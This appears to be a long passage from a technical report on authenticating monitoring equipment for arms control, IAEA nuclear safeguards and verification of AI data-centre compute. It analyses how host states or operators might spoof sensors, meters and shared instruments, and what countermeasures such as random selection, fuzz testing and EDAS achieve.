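Building the instrument from modules makes random selection cheaper. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six slabs, so that the monitor can take home a slab or two instead of an entire machine. For inexpensive parts that contain software, Kouzes and Fuller suggest repeating the selection before each use. But very small modules are easy to lose track of or hide in a hand.

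The monitor usually cannot take the instrument home after the inspection. Tolk notes that random selection is impossible once a system has measured a sensitive item, presumably because some trace of the measurement might remain inside. After that, the monitor depends on seals and on cryptographic checks that the installed software still matches a trusted copy.

Step 5 is also difficult because a realistic test needs several kilograms of plutonium, which only the host can provide at its facility. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could put a test source into the instrument without the host knowing which source it is. If the host knows, it will not send the trigger. An electronic pulse generator could imitate many different items, but it would bypass the detectors.

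The slides also list "no secret keys" among the design rules for both sides. That rule suits an instrument whose lights an inspector reads in person, but an unattended sensor needs a key to sign its data. If the sensor generates that key after the monitor has made its choice and both sides have sealed the housing, the copies taken home contain no secret that the host or monitor needs to protect.

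### The odds for a cheating host

Suppose there are N copies. The host alters t of them, and the monitor uses one and dismantles s others. The host succeeds if the copy in use is altered and none of the dismantled copies is. The chance of the first is t/N. Given that, the monitor draws its s copies from the N − 1 that remain, of which N − t are unaltered. The host's chance of success is therefore

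(t/N) × C(N − t, s) / C(N − 1, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

With ten copies, three of them dismantled, the results are:

| Copies altered | Cheating succeeds | Monitor finds an altered copy | Altered copies only among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% | 17% |
| 4 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% | 2% |

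The host does best by altering two copies, but it is then four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. A host more worried about exposure might alter only one. The last column matters too, because an altered spare could replace the first instrument when that one breaks down. The monitor should therefore repeat the random selection before it accepts a replacement.

Dismantling more copies helps only up to a point. A host that alters one of N copies has a 1 in N chance that the monitor will pick it for use, however many others the monitor dismantles. With ten copies, the host's best chance therefore cannot fall below 10 per cent. Making more copies also helps little unless the monitor dismantles more of them. If the monitor dismantles only three, the host's best chance stays above 10.5 per cent even with thousands of copies. With 20 copies and six dismantled, the host's best chance falls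 to 7 per cent.

The monitor's odds are much better if the host has to cheat with several instruments. Suppose the host needs altered instruments at five sites, each with its own ten copies. If it alters two copies at each site, it has about 1 chance in 24,000 of succeeding at all five, and the monitor has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one altered copy.

All these figures assume that dismantling always reveals an alteration. If the monitor's methods cannot detect a particular change, the host can make it in all ten copies and succeed every time. If the monitor has an even chance of having the right method, the host's best choice is still to alter all ten, and it succeeds half the time. Taking apart more copies would not help, since a method that misses the change in one copy will miss it in the rest. Simple parts are therefore important, because fully understanding a few circuit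 boards helps the monitor more than taking home many that it cannot fully understand.

Comparing equipment with reference copies fails if the alteration was made at the factory, because every copy, including the monitor's own, would contain the same flawed chip. Random selection protects only against changes to some of the copies, so blind buys and inspection of the design are needed to deal with changes to all of them.

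### Who should supply the equipment

| Supplier | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Instruments planned for Mayak | The host can meet its own secrecy and safety rules from the start | The monitor has to rule out hidden switches, often with little access |
| Monitor | Most IAEA safeguards instruments, the blend-down monitors | The monitor knows the equipment and can inspect it before shipment | The host has to rule out hidden transmitters and excess data, and approval may take years |
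| Both | The Los Alamos procedure | Both understand the design and can raise objections early | Development is slow, and somebody must guard every copy |

Equipment supplied by the monitoring side is the better choice where the readings are not very sensitive. The blend-down monitors show that a host will accept such equipment, at least when the host has a strong reason to. For secret measurements, the host is likely to insist on supplying the instrument. Luke expects this even if the two sides develop the instrument jointly, because the host's facilities have their own safety, health and security rules, which apply regardless of the treaty's terms.

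Joint ownership may therefore mean little in practice. An instrument can have two flags on the case and still have spent its last night alone with the host. Brotz's definition of the provider, as the last party with sole control, is a better guide than the contract. (The IAEA has separate rules for instruments that it shares with a plant's operator.)

Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose dividing the instrument itself into modules. Each party would supply the modules it cares about most, in an architecture that lets the other party trust them. This resembles Simmons's package of signing units from each side. But a pass or fail result can't be checked with a public key as a signature can, so trust in the result would depend much more on the connections between the modules.

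### Attempts at a standard checklist

Specialists have also tried to make vetting routine, so that the two sides do not have to argue over how to vet each new instrument. Kouzes and Fuller describe five "authentication assurance levels", adapted from an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Level 0 means nobody has done enough to justify any confidence. They regard level 1 as the minimum for monitoring equipment and level 3 as the preferred standard. At level 4, the highest, the developer must search systematically for covert channels, and independent assessors must confirm that the system resists attack.

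The levels help a government decide how much checking to pay for. They measure how thoroughly an instrument was checked, not the probability that it contains a hidden switch. The developer also has to cooperate from the design stage, so a monitor cannot raise an uncooperative host's finished instrument to level 3 by testing it harder.

A later American project drew up a checklist for authentication and certification and had other specialists review it. *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) describes the checklist's first trial, on a fairly simple handheld radiation detector. In the initial phase, non-destructive laboratory tests of the hardware and software established a baseline for judging copies of the instrument in the field. The monitor has a clear reason to reject a copy that differs from the baseline, but one that matches is only as trustworthy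 as the laboratory instrument, and non-destructive tests might miss a switch that the manufacturer had built into both.

The trial was also an easy case because it involved a single small device and no foreign host objecting to the tests. Glaser found in 2018 that almost thirty years of research on warhead measurements had produced several prototypes but no viable, widely accepted system. Benz and Tolk describe the same difficulty and add that programmable devices make it worse.

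## Checking that the sensor sees the real thing

An instrument whose design, housing and keys pass every check can still mislead the monitor, because it measures only what reaches it. The host can shield a radiation detector so that it counts too little, or place a source beside it to stand in for missing material. The host can also move the detector, and doubling its distance from a small source cuts the count to a quarter.

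The signature on a misleading reading is still valid, as it is when the host runs a cable around a power meter. If a detector that used to record 1,000 counts a second now records 250, the host may have removed three quarters of the material or moved the detector back. To tell which, the monitor needs evidence outside the signed message. It can compare the reading with other measurements that the host would also have to falsify, or test the sensor with a stimulus that the host could not predict.

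### Checking a station against its neighbours

The ground is never completely still, so a working seismometer always records some noise. The test-ban network backs up its signatures with geophysical analysis that uses this noise. If someone lifts the instrument off the rock or feeds a recording into its cable, the noise will probably change.

Distant earthquakes provide a further test at no cost. Suppose two stations have recorded a hundred of them, and the signal at station A has typically been 1.3 times as strong as at station B. If the ratio falls to 0.6 and stays there, something has changed at one of the stations, and a third station can show which. The host could not pass this check by replaying old data, because the old data would not contain the new earthquakes. But a more capable host could install its own seismometer nearby and send a live copy of the signal, editing it when necessary.

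Faking a distant seismic event is harder with a group of seismometers than with one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes two arrays in Norway, each with 25 seismometers in a circle 3 kilometres across. Analysts can tune such an array to waves arriving from a chosen direction at a chosen speed. To imitate a distant event, a host would have to feed each of the 25 instruments the right signal, delayed by the right fraction of a second. But all 25 are on the host's land, so a host that can tamper with one can eventually tamper with the rest.

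Stations in other countries provide a better check, but if they are too far away to detect a small or muffled explosion, their records will contain no signal to compare with the sensor's.

The network also keeps station equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The data centre in Vienna monitors the switch, which can detect someone opening the door but not someone running heavy machinery outside.

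Watching for sudden changes does not catch slow ones. CTBTO (2025) requires seismic stations to stay within 5 per cent in amplitude and 5 degrees in phase, but warns that the yearly electrical calibration may miss long-term trends. A host that reduced a station's sensitivity by 1 per cent a month would cut it by 11 per cent in a year. The host would gain little, because magnitude is logarithmic and an 11 per cent loss lowers an event's measured magnitude by only about 0.05.

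### How much a data centre could hide

In a data centre, an error of a few per cent matters much more. Consider a site whose declared computers and supporting equipment use 100 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and for simplicity assume that a single water circuit carries it all away. The monitor then has three figures that should agree:

- The electricity meter is accurate to 0.5 per cent, the upper figure for good billing meters, or 0.5 megawatts.
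- The monitor calculates the heat removed from the water's flow and its rise in temperature. This example assumes an error of 3 per cent, or 3 megawatts. If the water warms by 10 °C, an error of 0.2 °C in that rise and 1 per cent in the flow would be enough to cause it.
- The monitor predicts how much power the declared work should need. The example assumes an error of 5 per cent, or 5 megawatts.

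To avoid accusing an honest host, the monitor raises an alarm only if two figures differ by more than the sum of their errors. The table shows how much the host could hide without raising an alarm, assuming, as before, that each H100 and its cooling draw 1.6 kilowatts.

| Supply to the hidden chips | Comparison that limits them | Limit if all three figures are exact | Limit if the errors favour the host |
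|---|---|---|---|
| Metered power, metered cooling | Electricity with declared work | 5.5 MW (3,400 H100s) | 11 MW (6,900 H100s) |
| Cable around the meter, metered cooling | Electricity with heat | 3.5 MW (2,200 H100s) | 7 MW (4,400 H100s) |
| Cable around the meter, separate cooling | None | None | None |

The limits in the last column are twice as high because the host can start from below the expected value. If the declared work needs 95 megawatts instead of the expected 100, and the electricity meter reads half a megawatt low, the host can add 11 megawatts before the alarm goes off. Even the smallest figure in the table is more than a hundred times the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty that Parshall uses.

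The host can learn the electricity meter's error by installing a better meter of its own, and it can influence how much power the declared work needs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured that Nvidia's A100 chip uses 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules for one operation in a common 16-bit number format, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. A host could therefore run the declared operations on numbers that take little energy to multiply and use the saved energy for hidden work.

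Kimpson and colleagues tried this with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. In the best case for the cheat, the hidden work came to 41 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time in the declared format. They also calculated an upper limit of 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. The limit falls to 5.9 per cent under much stricter conditions. These require the monitor to, among other things, rerun the declared work on its own hardware and know the clock speed of the host's chips, and nobody yet has a deployable way to observe that speed. The 5 per cent error in the example is therefore generous to the monitor. If the error were 40 per cent, the host could hide 40 megawatts on the metered supply.

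A more accurate electricity meter would do little to help detect a cable that bypasses it. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a laboratory meter accurate to 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of the measuring range. Similar accuracy at this site would lower the 3.5-megawatt detection limit only to about 3.1 megawatts. Reducing the heat measurement error to 1 per cent would lower the limit to 1.5 megawatts, which is still enough to power more than 900 chips.

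Comparing the figures over a longer period removes random fluctuations but not calibration errors. It also prevents the host from hiding heat by storing it. A tank of 1,000 cubic metres of water can absorb the heat from a hidden 5-megawatt load for a little over two hours if it warms by 10 °C, but the heat has to come out eventually.

The comparison is also useless if the host can falsify every figure in it. Warming the cold-water pipe beside its temperature probe by half a degree would remove 5 megawatts of heat from the record. The heat sensors therefore need the same signatures and enclosures as the electricity meter. The chips' built-in power sensors are a poor substitute. The host controls them, and *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that those in the A100 and H100 sample only a quarter of the running time.

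If the hidden chips have their own power and cooling, all three figures still agree, and the monitor needs another way to find them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that data centres have no hidden rooms. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A separate 5-megawatt hall could therefore go undetected by both the site's meters and the satellites.

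### When the baseline is false

Checks against a sensor's own history assume that the history is trustworthy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, shows how badly that assumption can fail. Kimpson recorded the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip while it did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

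The host could defeat the method by running some training while the monitor recorded the permitted work. Mixing a minute and a half of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to be working. A test with openly declared training would not have exposed the problem either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of that training.

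### Random settings for a returned detector

A monitor can avoid this problem by recording the baseline before the host touches the instrument. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, do this with a gamma-ray detector and add random settings, so that the host cannot prepare for the test:

1. The inspector places a small caesium-137 source in front of the trusted detector and takes 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. For each one, the inspector picks random values for settings such as the amplification and the computer's clock.
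2. The inspector stores the results and keeps the sequence of settings secret.
3. The host takes the detector away for certification and may tamper with it.
4. After the treaty measurement, the host returns the detector immediately, so that it has no time to undo any tampering. The inspector repeats the 100 measurements with the same settings and compares each result with the original.

Each result is a spectrum, a list of counts in 1,024 energy channels. Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector never gives exactly the same spectrum twice. If a channel has p counts in the original and p′ in the repeat, the inspector calculates

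(p − p′)² / (p + p′)

and averages this over all the channels. Chance alone gives an average of about 1. A channel with 100 counts in one spectrum and 120 in the other contributes 1.8, while one with 100 and 200 contributes 33.

Vavrek and colleagues tested two kinds of tampering. Each replaced functions in a widely used software library while the program was running, so inspecting the detector's own code would not have revealed the tampering. In one, the malicious code duplicated a tenth of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm, the scheduled time of the inspection. A host could then present a warhead with a tenth of its material missing. The random clock settings ranged from 1 to 4 pm, so about a third of them activated the code. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm level of 2, compared with none for the untampered detector.

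The other kind of tampering, which did not depend on the time, used code that compared the total count with an expected value and added or dropped counts to bring the total closer. The random settings changed the total, which triggered the code, and 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded an alarm level of 4. One comparison from the untampered detector was also far too high, probably because the detector had just started up.

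These results do not establish reliable error rates. The team set the alarm levels by hand, and probably needed the higher one because the detector's response had drifted. This type of detector is sensitive to temperature, but the team made both sets of measurements in the same place within a few hours. A detector in real use might return months later from a much colder building. If each comparison has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 100 comparisons have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Requiring five alarms to fail a detector would cut the chance of wrongly failing it to about 0.3 per cent, and both tampered detectors would still have failed. But a change in temperature affects many comparisons at once, so requiring more alarms would not solve the problem of false alarms caused by temperature.

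The test would also miss some hidden triggers. Code that activates only in response to plutonium stays inactive when the source is caesium, so inspectors may need plutonium or uranium standards. The test can't detect code that deletes itself after the inspection unless the inspector runs it before the deletion. The method is of limited use behind an information barrier, which typically releases only one to six bits per measurement.

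### Comparing different detectors

The original baseline covers only the settings the inspector tried before handing over the detector. If someone later thinks of a new attack, the inspector can no longer record how the untouched detector would have responded. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares the suspect detector with a "golden copy", a similar detector that never leaves the inspector's laboratory.

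They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one dating from 1985 or earlier. The malicious code duplicated half of the gamma rays, but only on Sundays. The inspector's clock settings covered a week, so about one measurement in seven activated the code.

Two untampered detectors differed from each other far more than one detector differed from itself. The statistic was about 0.6 when Li and colleagues compared a detector with its own baseline, but mostly between 3 and 15 when they compared different detectors, so a fixed alarm level was no longer enough. When they plotted the statistic against the width of the detector's electronic pulse, one of the random settings, the untampered measurements formed a curve and the tampered ones lay clearly above it.

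They judged this by eye and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. They also made the tampering easier to detect by duplicating half of the gamma rays, whereas the code in the earlier study duplicated only a tenth. For two otherwise identical detectors, duplicating a tenth would reduce the excess to about a twentieth, and normal differences between detectors might hide it. Damage or a different environment could also look like tampering. Comparing a detector with its own baseline is more sensitive, but the golden copy is a useful fallback when the inspector has no baseline.

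### Radio waves in a sealed room

Random tests of a detector show how it responds to the inspector's source, but not whether the host has moved the objects being monitored. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) apply unpredictable challenges to an entire room. They put two antennas, 20 small motor-driven mirrors and several empty steel drums in a steel container 6 metres long. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the mirrors, walls and drums on their way to the other. The strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz serves as a fingerprint of the room.

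During a single visit, the monitor installs the equipment, records the fingerprints for a secret list of random sets of mirror positions, and seals the room. Later, it sends the host one set at a time. The host must quickly turn the mirrors to those positions and return the new fingerprint, which the monitor compares with the recorded one. The monitor uses each set only once, and can mix in random sets that are not on its list so that the host does not know which answers the monitor can check.

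The method can detect very small movements. When one drum was moved by about 1 millimetre, the change in the fingerprint exceeded the average variation over four weeks by more than three standard deviations. Moving it 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it. The method needs no secret key at the site, no secure communication link and no tamper-resistant sensor.

Its security depends on the host being unable to predict the fingerprints. The mirrors have at least 8^20, or about 10^18, distinguishable combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, measuring them all would take more than 14 billion years. But a neural network can learn the pattern from a small fraction of them. Tobisch and colleagues trained one on about a million examples, and it could not fool the monitor when 16 to 20 mirrors were in use. They extrapolate that 11 million examples would defeat 20 mirrors, and that a host could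 collect these in about eight weeks of continuous measurement.

Eight weeks is short for an agreement meant to last years. The random decoy requests also give the host more examples to learn from. More mirrors would lengthen the process, and the monitor could return periodically to change the room and record new fingerprints.

The method also assumes that nothing in the room changes for legitimate reasons. Temperature and humidity alter the fingerprint, and the four-week test was too short to show much about the effects of years of rust or sagging shelves. In a working data hall, technicians replacing servers and moving cables would set off constant alarms. The method would work better in a closed meter cabinet. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) uses the same principle inside a computer case to detect someone opening it, inserting a probe or moving a cable.

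An unchanged fingerprint also does not show what was in the room at the start. Radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through steel, so a drum that was empty when the monitor sealed the room would pass every later test.

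## Sharing instruments and data with the operator

Inspectors need many instruments to compare readings, and the operator of a large nuclear plant has usually installed some suitable ones already. The IAEA can save a lot by using them, but it then relies on equipment that the inspected party also uses and may own. The agency calls an instrument "joint-use equipment" if both IAEA inspectors and the operator or state use its readings.

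### Why the IAEA shares

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with states, the agency "shall make full use of the State's system" of accounting for nuclear material and avoid unnecessary duplication. This requirement makes it harder for the agency to insist on a second set of scales beside the operator's, but does not oblige it to trust the operator's scales.

There are also practical reasons to share instruments. In an automated plant, the best places for sensors are often deep inside the process areas, where a second instrument is expensive and installing and servicing it exposes people to radiation. Ross, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, add that a duplicate is often impossible because there is no room, nobody can reach the spot, or it would create a safety problem. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Shared-Use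 Equipment for Safeguards*, point out that the IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget.

The main risk is that sharing helps an operator who wants to cheat. The operator learns exactly how well the instrument performs and may see the data directly. An operator who knows that a detector misses anything under 50 grams knows how much can be carried past it in one trip. Tolk and Zendel also warn that outsiders may doubt the independence of the IAEA's conclusions, and that protecting a shared instrument may cost more than sharing it saves.

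### The terms of a joint-use arrangement

The IAEA shares equipment only under a formal arrangement with everyone who will use it. These users can include the operator, the state's nuclear authority and a regional inspectorate such as Euratom, which covers the European Union. The IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards must approve each arrangement.

The agency makes a vulnerability analysis before authorising any instrument. For shared instruments, it also requires an analysis of the system as the partners will use it, because sharing can open new routes of attack. A scale that is secure when only inspectors use it may be less secure once a cable carries its readings to the operator's control room.

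The arrangement then restricts what the partner can do:

- The equipment stays under IAEA seals or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA must approve all upgrades and software patches and install them itself.
- The partner may have to wait for the data, and may never see some of them.

The partners should also agree in advance how to handle calibration and routine maintenance.

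Operators have good reason to dislike these terms. If a sealed scale that the production line depends on breaks down at night, the operator cannot open it until an inspector arrives. The rule on patches also creates a problem for the IAEA. It prevents an operator from slipping in altered software, but a known security flaw stays open until the agency can send someone to fix it.

Operators who ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them may have trustworthy staff, but the agency has to defend its conclusions to governments that have never met those staff and may be rivals of the state concerned. The agency is right to insist on the seals, but it should then make sure repairs are quick, for example by keeping sealed spare parts on site.

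Some operator instruments can never meet all the requirements. The IAEA may still use their data if other measures can authenticate them, or use them to check the consistency of better evidence. Inspectors made such checks at WAK, a small reprocessing plant in Germany that ran from 1971 to 1990. They copied readings by hand from the paper strip charts of 25 tanks and used them to resolve discrepancies. Nobody had authenticated the charts, but Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, judge that falsifying many of them consistently would have taken the operator a great deal of work. It would take less work in a modern plant, where a program could alter the digital records of 25 tanks together.

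### Rokkasho

The IAEA's largest experiment with sharing was at Rokkasho in northern Japan, in a plant built to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. WAK handled about 30 tonnes a year and produced around 300 kilograms of plutonium. At the same ratio, Rokkasho would produce 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an error of 0.1 per cent would be 8 kilograms, which the IAEA assumes is enough for a state to make a bomb.

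An international group of more than 50 experts, which met between 1988 and 1992, recognised that measurements alone could not reliably reveal the loss of such a small share in time. The IAEA therefore decided to monitor the flow of material through the whole plant, using more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

The IAEA could not afford all the equipment by itself, and there was not enough room for each party to have its own. The experts preferred independent instruments but accepted sharing where money or space ran short. Ehinger and Johnson list 18 systems of installed or portable equipment. The IAEA shares 12 of them with the Japanese state's inspectors and five with both the state and the operator. Only a portable set for weighing bottles of uranium oxide and checking their enrichment is the IAEA's alone.

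Sharing with state inspectors is risky even if the operator never sees the data, because the state could tell the operator how the equipment works. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) therefore calls for protection against the state and the operator working together to defeat the IAEA's measures.

The plant's liquid tanks show how the IAEA divided its effort. Each tank has narrow tubes through which the operator blows air into the liquid. The pressure needed to push bubbles out of a tube depends on the depth and density of the liquid above its lower end. If the ends of two tubes are a height d apart and the pressures in them are p₁ and p₂, the density is

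(p₁ − p₂) / (g × d),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing either pressure by g times the density gives the depth of the liquid above that tube's end. A calibration table turns this into a volume, and volume times density gives the mass.

For the 12 most important tanks, the IAEA connected its own pressure gauges to the operator's tubes (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014, *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*). These gauges measured volume with an uncertainty of 0.05 per cent. For 80 other vessels, the IAEA copies the signal from the operator's instruments.

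Even the IAEA's own gauges depend on the operator's tubes. If air leaks from a tube, the pressure falls, and a working gauge shows too little liquid. An innocent mistake caused a similar fault while engineers were testing the plant. Bubbles collected under protective sheaths around the tubes in the tank used to measure incoming dissolved fuel, which made the pressure readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense. The IAEA now monitors the airflow on the two most critical tanks.

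Software compares the volume that leaves one vessel with the volume that reaches the next, so an operator who falsified one gauge would have to falsify others along the route. The operator could do this on the 80 vessels where it controls the instruments, but the false figures would also have to fit the readings from the IAEA's 12 tanks.

The inspectors also share the operator's sampling system. Small vials travel through air-driven tubes at 20 metres a second to 23 sampling benches, where a needle fills them from the chosen tank. The IAEA installed its own detectors along the tubes to track each vial and record its travel time. A 300-metre trip takes 15 seconds, so anyone who stopped a vial to swap its contents would probably add a noticeable delay. Surprise sampling is difficult because the system can sample only a few tanks at once and must be scheduled in advance.

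The IAEA planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in drums of low-activity waste, but dropped the plan because authentication cost too much. Instead, inspectors choose drums at random and measure them with their own gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes a drum and should detect less than a gram of plutonium.

Most of the shared systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost considerably. The IAEA was partly responsible, because it could not state its requirements when the operator first provided the plans. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the agency to own and control the equipment, although a lack of space will always force some sharing. They do not give the costs of the two options, so their conclusion rests on experience.

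### Declaring before seeing the data

The operator of a safeguarded plant declares how much material it has, and the IAEA checks the declaration against its own measurements. Under Tolk and Zendel's rule, the operator should not see those measurements until it has made its declaration. Otherwise, it could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors.

Suppose an IAEA scale has a random error of 0.5 kilograms (one standard deviation), and the operator sees each reading before declaring a weight. The scale shows 39.6 kilograms for a batch of plutonium that weighs 40, so the operator declares 39.6, which matches the reading exactly, and keeps 0.4. If the scale shows 40.3 for the next 40-kilogram batch, the operator declares the true weight, and the inspector dismisses the difference as normal error. Half the readings are low, by 0.4 kilograms on average. An operator who does this each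 time gains about 0.2 kilograms a batch, or 20 kilograms over 100 batches.

An inspector who checks each batch separately would find no unusual discrepancy, but one who adds up all the batches would find that the readings exceed the declarations by about 20 kilograms. For an honest operator, the standard deviation of the total is only 5 kilograms (0.5 times the square root of 100).

A more careful operator could stay within the limits of that check too. Suppose the IAEA raises an alarm if the total difference exceeds 15 kilograms. An operator who sees every reading can keep a running total and stop just short of the limit. It could then take 15 kilograms on average with almost no risk. If it has to declare before seeing the readings, it cannot know how the errors will add up, and taking 15 kilograms would set off the alarm half the time.

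Constant errors are harder to deal with. If the scale always reads 0.2 kilograms low, an operator who knows this can keep 0.2 kilograms from every batch. After 100 batches it has 20 kilograms, and the declared and measured totals still agree. Releasing the data late does not prevent this, because the operator can discover the error by comparing old IAEA readings with those of its own, more accurate scale. This is a good reason to withhold some readings permanently and to recalibrate the scale with weights that the inspectors control.

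The IAEA also has to keep its readings secret on their way out of the plant. Tolk and Zendel treat any unencrypted data that leave a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared. The American seismic station, by contrast, sent everything in plain text so that the host could check it. The IAEA can keep its readings secret and still let the host check them if it encrypts the readings it intends to share and hands over the key after the declaration.

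Because of the delay, an operator that needs a week to work out its inventory has to wait a week for any data it wants from the shared instruments. Johnson and Ehinger therefore say that the operator must do its own measuring and reporting as fast as possible.

The rule cannot protect the IAEA when the readings come from the operator's own instruments, as they do for Rokkasho's 80 less important vessels. The operator sees these readings first, so if one is low, the operator can declare the low figure and the IAEA's copy will match.

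### Hiding triggers and failures

An operator can learn something useful from a shared system even if it cannot read the data. Many cameras record only when another sensor, such as a motion or radiation detector, triggers them. An operator that can tell when the camera starts can find out how sensitive the trigger is.

Suppose a radiation detector at a door starts a camera whenever the count passes a secret threshold. The operator can bring a weak source through the door and watch for activity on the camera's data cable. It then tries stronger or weaker sources, depending on whether the last one started the camera. By halving the remaining range at each attempt, it can narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the original range in ten attempts. It then knows how much shielding it needs to get material past the detector without starting the camera.

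Encrypting the pictures does not hide that the camera is running, because a burst of encrypted data reveals it just as clearly. Tolk and Zendel say only that the trigger signal must be obscured. The system could do this by sending messages of the same size at regular intervals, filled with meaningless data when there is nothing to report. The camera would also have to run without a detectable light, click, electromagnetic emission or change in power use.

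Equipment failures also need to be kept secret from the operator. Tolk and Zendel consider them especially troublesome for seals. If an electronic seal stops working on Friday evening and the operator knows that the next inspector will come on Monday, the operator has the weekend to open the container. An operator that does not know about the failure would have to assume that opening the container is as risky as on any other day.

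The operator may still notice when a shared instrument fails, and it needs to know about the failure if production depends on the readings. Other sensors, such as a camera that covers the seal, can then protect the material until someone repairs the instrument.

### Copying the operator's signal

Sandia and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which lets inspectors use an operator's instrument without taking control of it. EDAS copies, or "branches", data from the cable between the instrument and the operator's computer. The operator keeps its instrument and can repair it at any time, and the inspectorate gets a signed copy of every reading.

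A small junction box on the cable does the work:

1. The operator's signal wires run through the box without a break. Resistors connect them to a listening circuit, so that a fault in the box does not disturb the signal.
2. An isolator passes data from the cable to the box's processor but lets nothing back. The inspectors therefore cannot send commands to the instrument.
3. The processor groups the data into packets and adds the time, a packet number, the identity of the box and the direction in which the data were travelling.
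4. The box signs and encrypts each packet and sends it to the inspectors' computer.
5. That computer decrypts the packet, checks the signature and stores the data.

The copy must match the original byte for byte and include both the commands sent to the instrument and its replies. Ross and colleagues prefer public-key signatures because these let the operator check the data too.

The operator's requirements shaped the design at least as much as the inspectors' did. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, describe non-interference as the overriding requirement. The signal must continue unchanged even if the box loses power, and the operator must be able to bypass the box at any time. Because a bypass is an easy way to stop the flow of copied data, the inspectors need to know when the operator uses it.

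Because the box must not interfere with the instrument, it also cannot guarantee a perfect copy of the data. The clocks in the instrument and the box drift slightly, so the box can in theory misread a bit. A changed bit in the last digit of a weight hardly matters, but one in a barcode could turn a P into a Q. Computers on an ordinary network would detect the error and send the data again, but the box can only receive data, so it cannot request a repeat. In *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues tried for several months to provoke such an error and never succeeded.

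The box copies data without interpreting them, so inspectors also need to know what each message means. An operator could privately agree with its staff that "on" means "off", and the copy would then be accurate but misleading.

### The Springfields trial

Euratom and Sandia tried the system at Westinghouse's Springfields fuel factory in north-west England. They put one box on a barcode scanner and another on a scale, at a point where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave the site. The trial collected data for nine months and ended in November 2015.

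Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the EDAS boxes copied 698 barcode scans and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

Together, the two sets of data revealed more than either did alone. Suppose a cylinder weighs 2,900 kilograms when the scanner first reads its barcode and 650 kilograms when the scanner reads it again 17 days later. Inspectors can infer that the cylinder arrived full and left nearly empty after the factory used 2,250 kilograms of its contents. With data on enough cylinders, they can estimate how much uranium the factory processes each month. According to the test plan, an operator might consider such totals sensitive even if it did not object to sharing a single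 weight.

The trial shows that the boxes could copy real data for months without disturbing a working factory. It says little about resistance to cheating, because the operator was cooperating and nobody was trying to deceive the inspectors. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, list several weaknesses that a dishonest operator could have used:

| Weakness in the trial version | How a dishonest operator could use it | Change in the next version |
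|---|---|---|
| The clock reset whenever the power failed | Cut the power to make the recorded times unreliable | A battery-backed clock accurate to 5 parts per million, or under 3 minutes a year |
| The box could not detect a disconnected signal cable | Bypass the box and let the inspectors think the scale was idle | Detection of disconnected cables |
| The box did not monitor unused wires in the cable | Send the true readings on a spare wire and false ones on the usual wire | Monitoring of unused wires |
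| No tamper-indicating enclosure protected the keys | Open the box, copy the signing key and forge readings | Tamper sensors that destroy the key in about 50 microseconds |

The newer box also reacts to abnormal voltages and temperatures, which attackers can use to disrupt a chip's defences. Its parts cost roughly $350 per box when bought for ten boxes, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle to its use. By December 2016 the team had built prototypes and was still testing them. The second important trial, in which skilled attackers try to make the new box sign false data, would cost far more than the parts.

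### What happens before the copy

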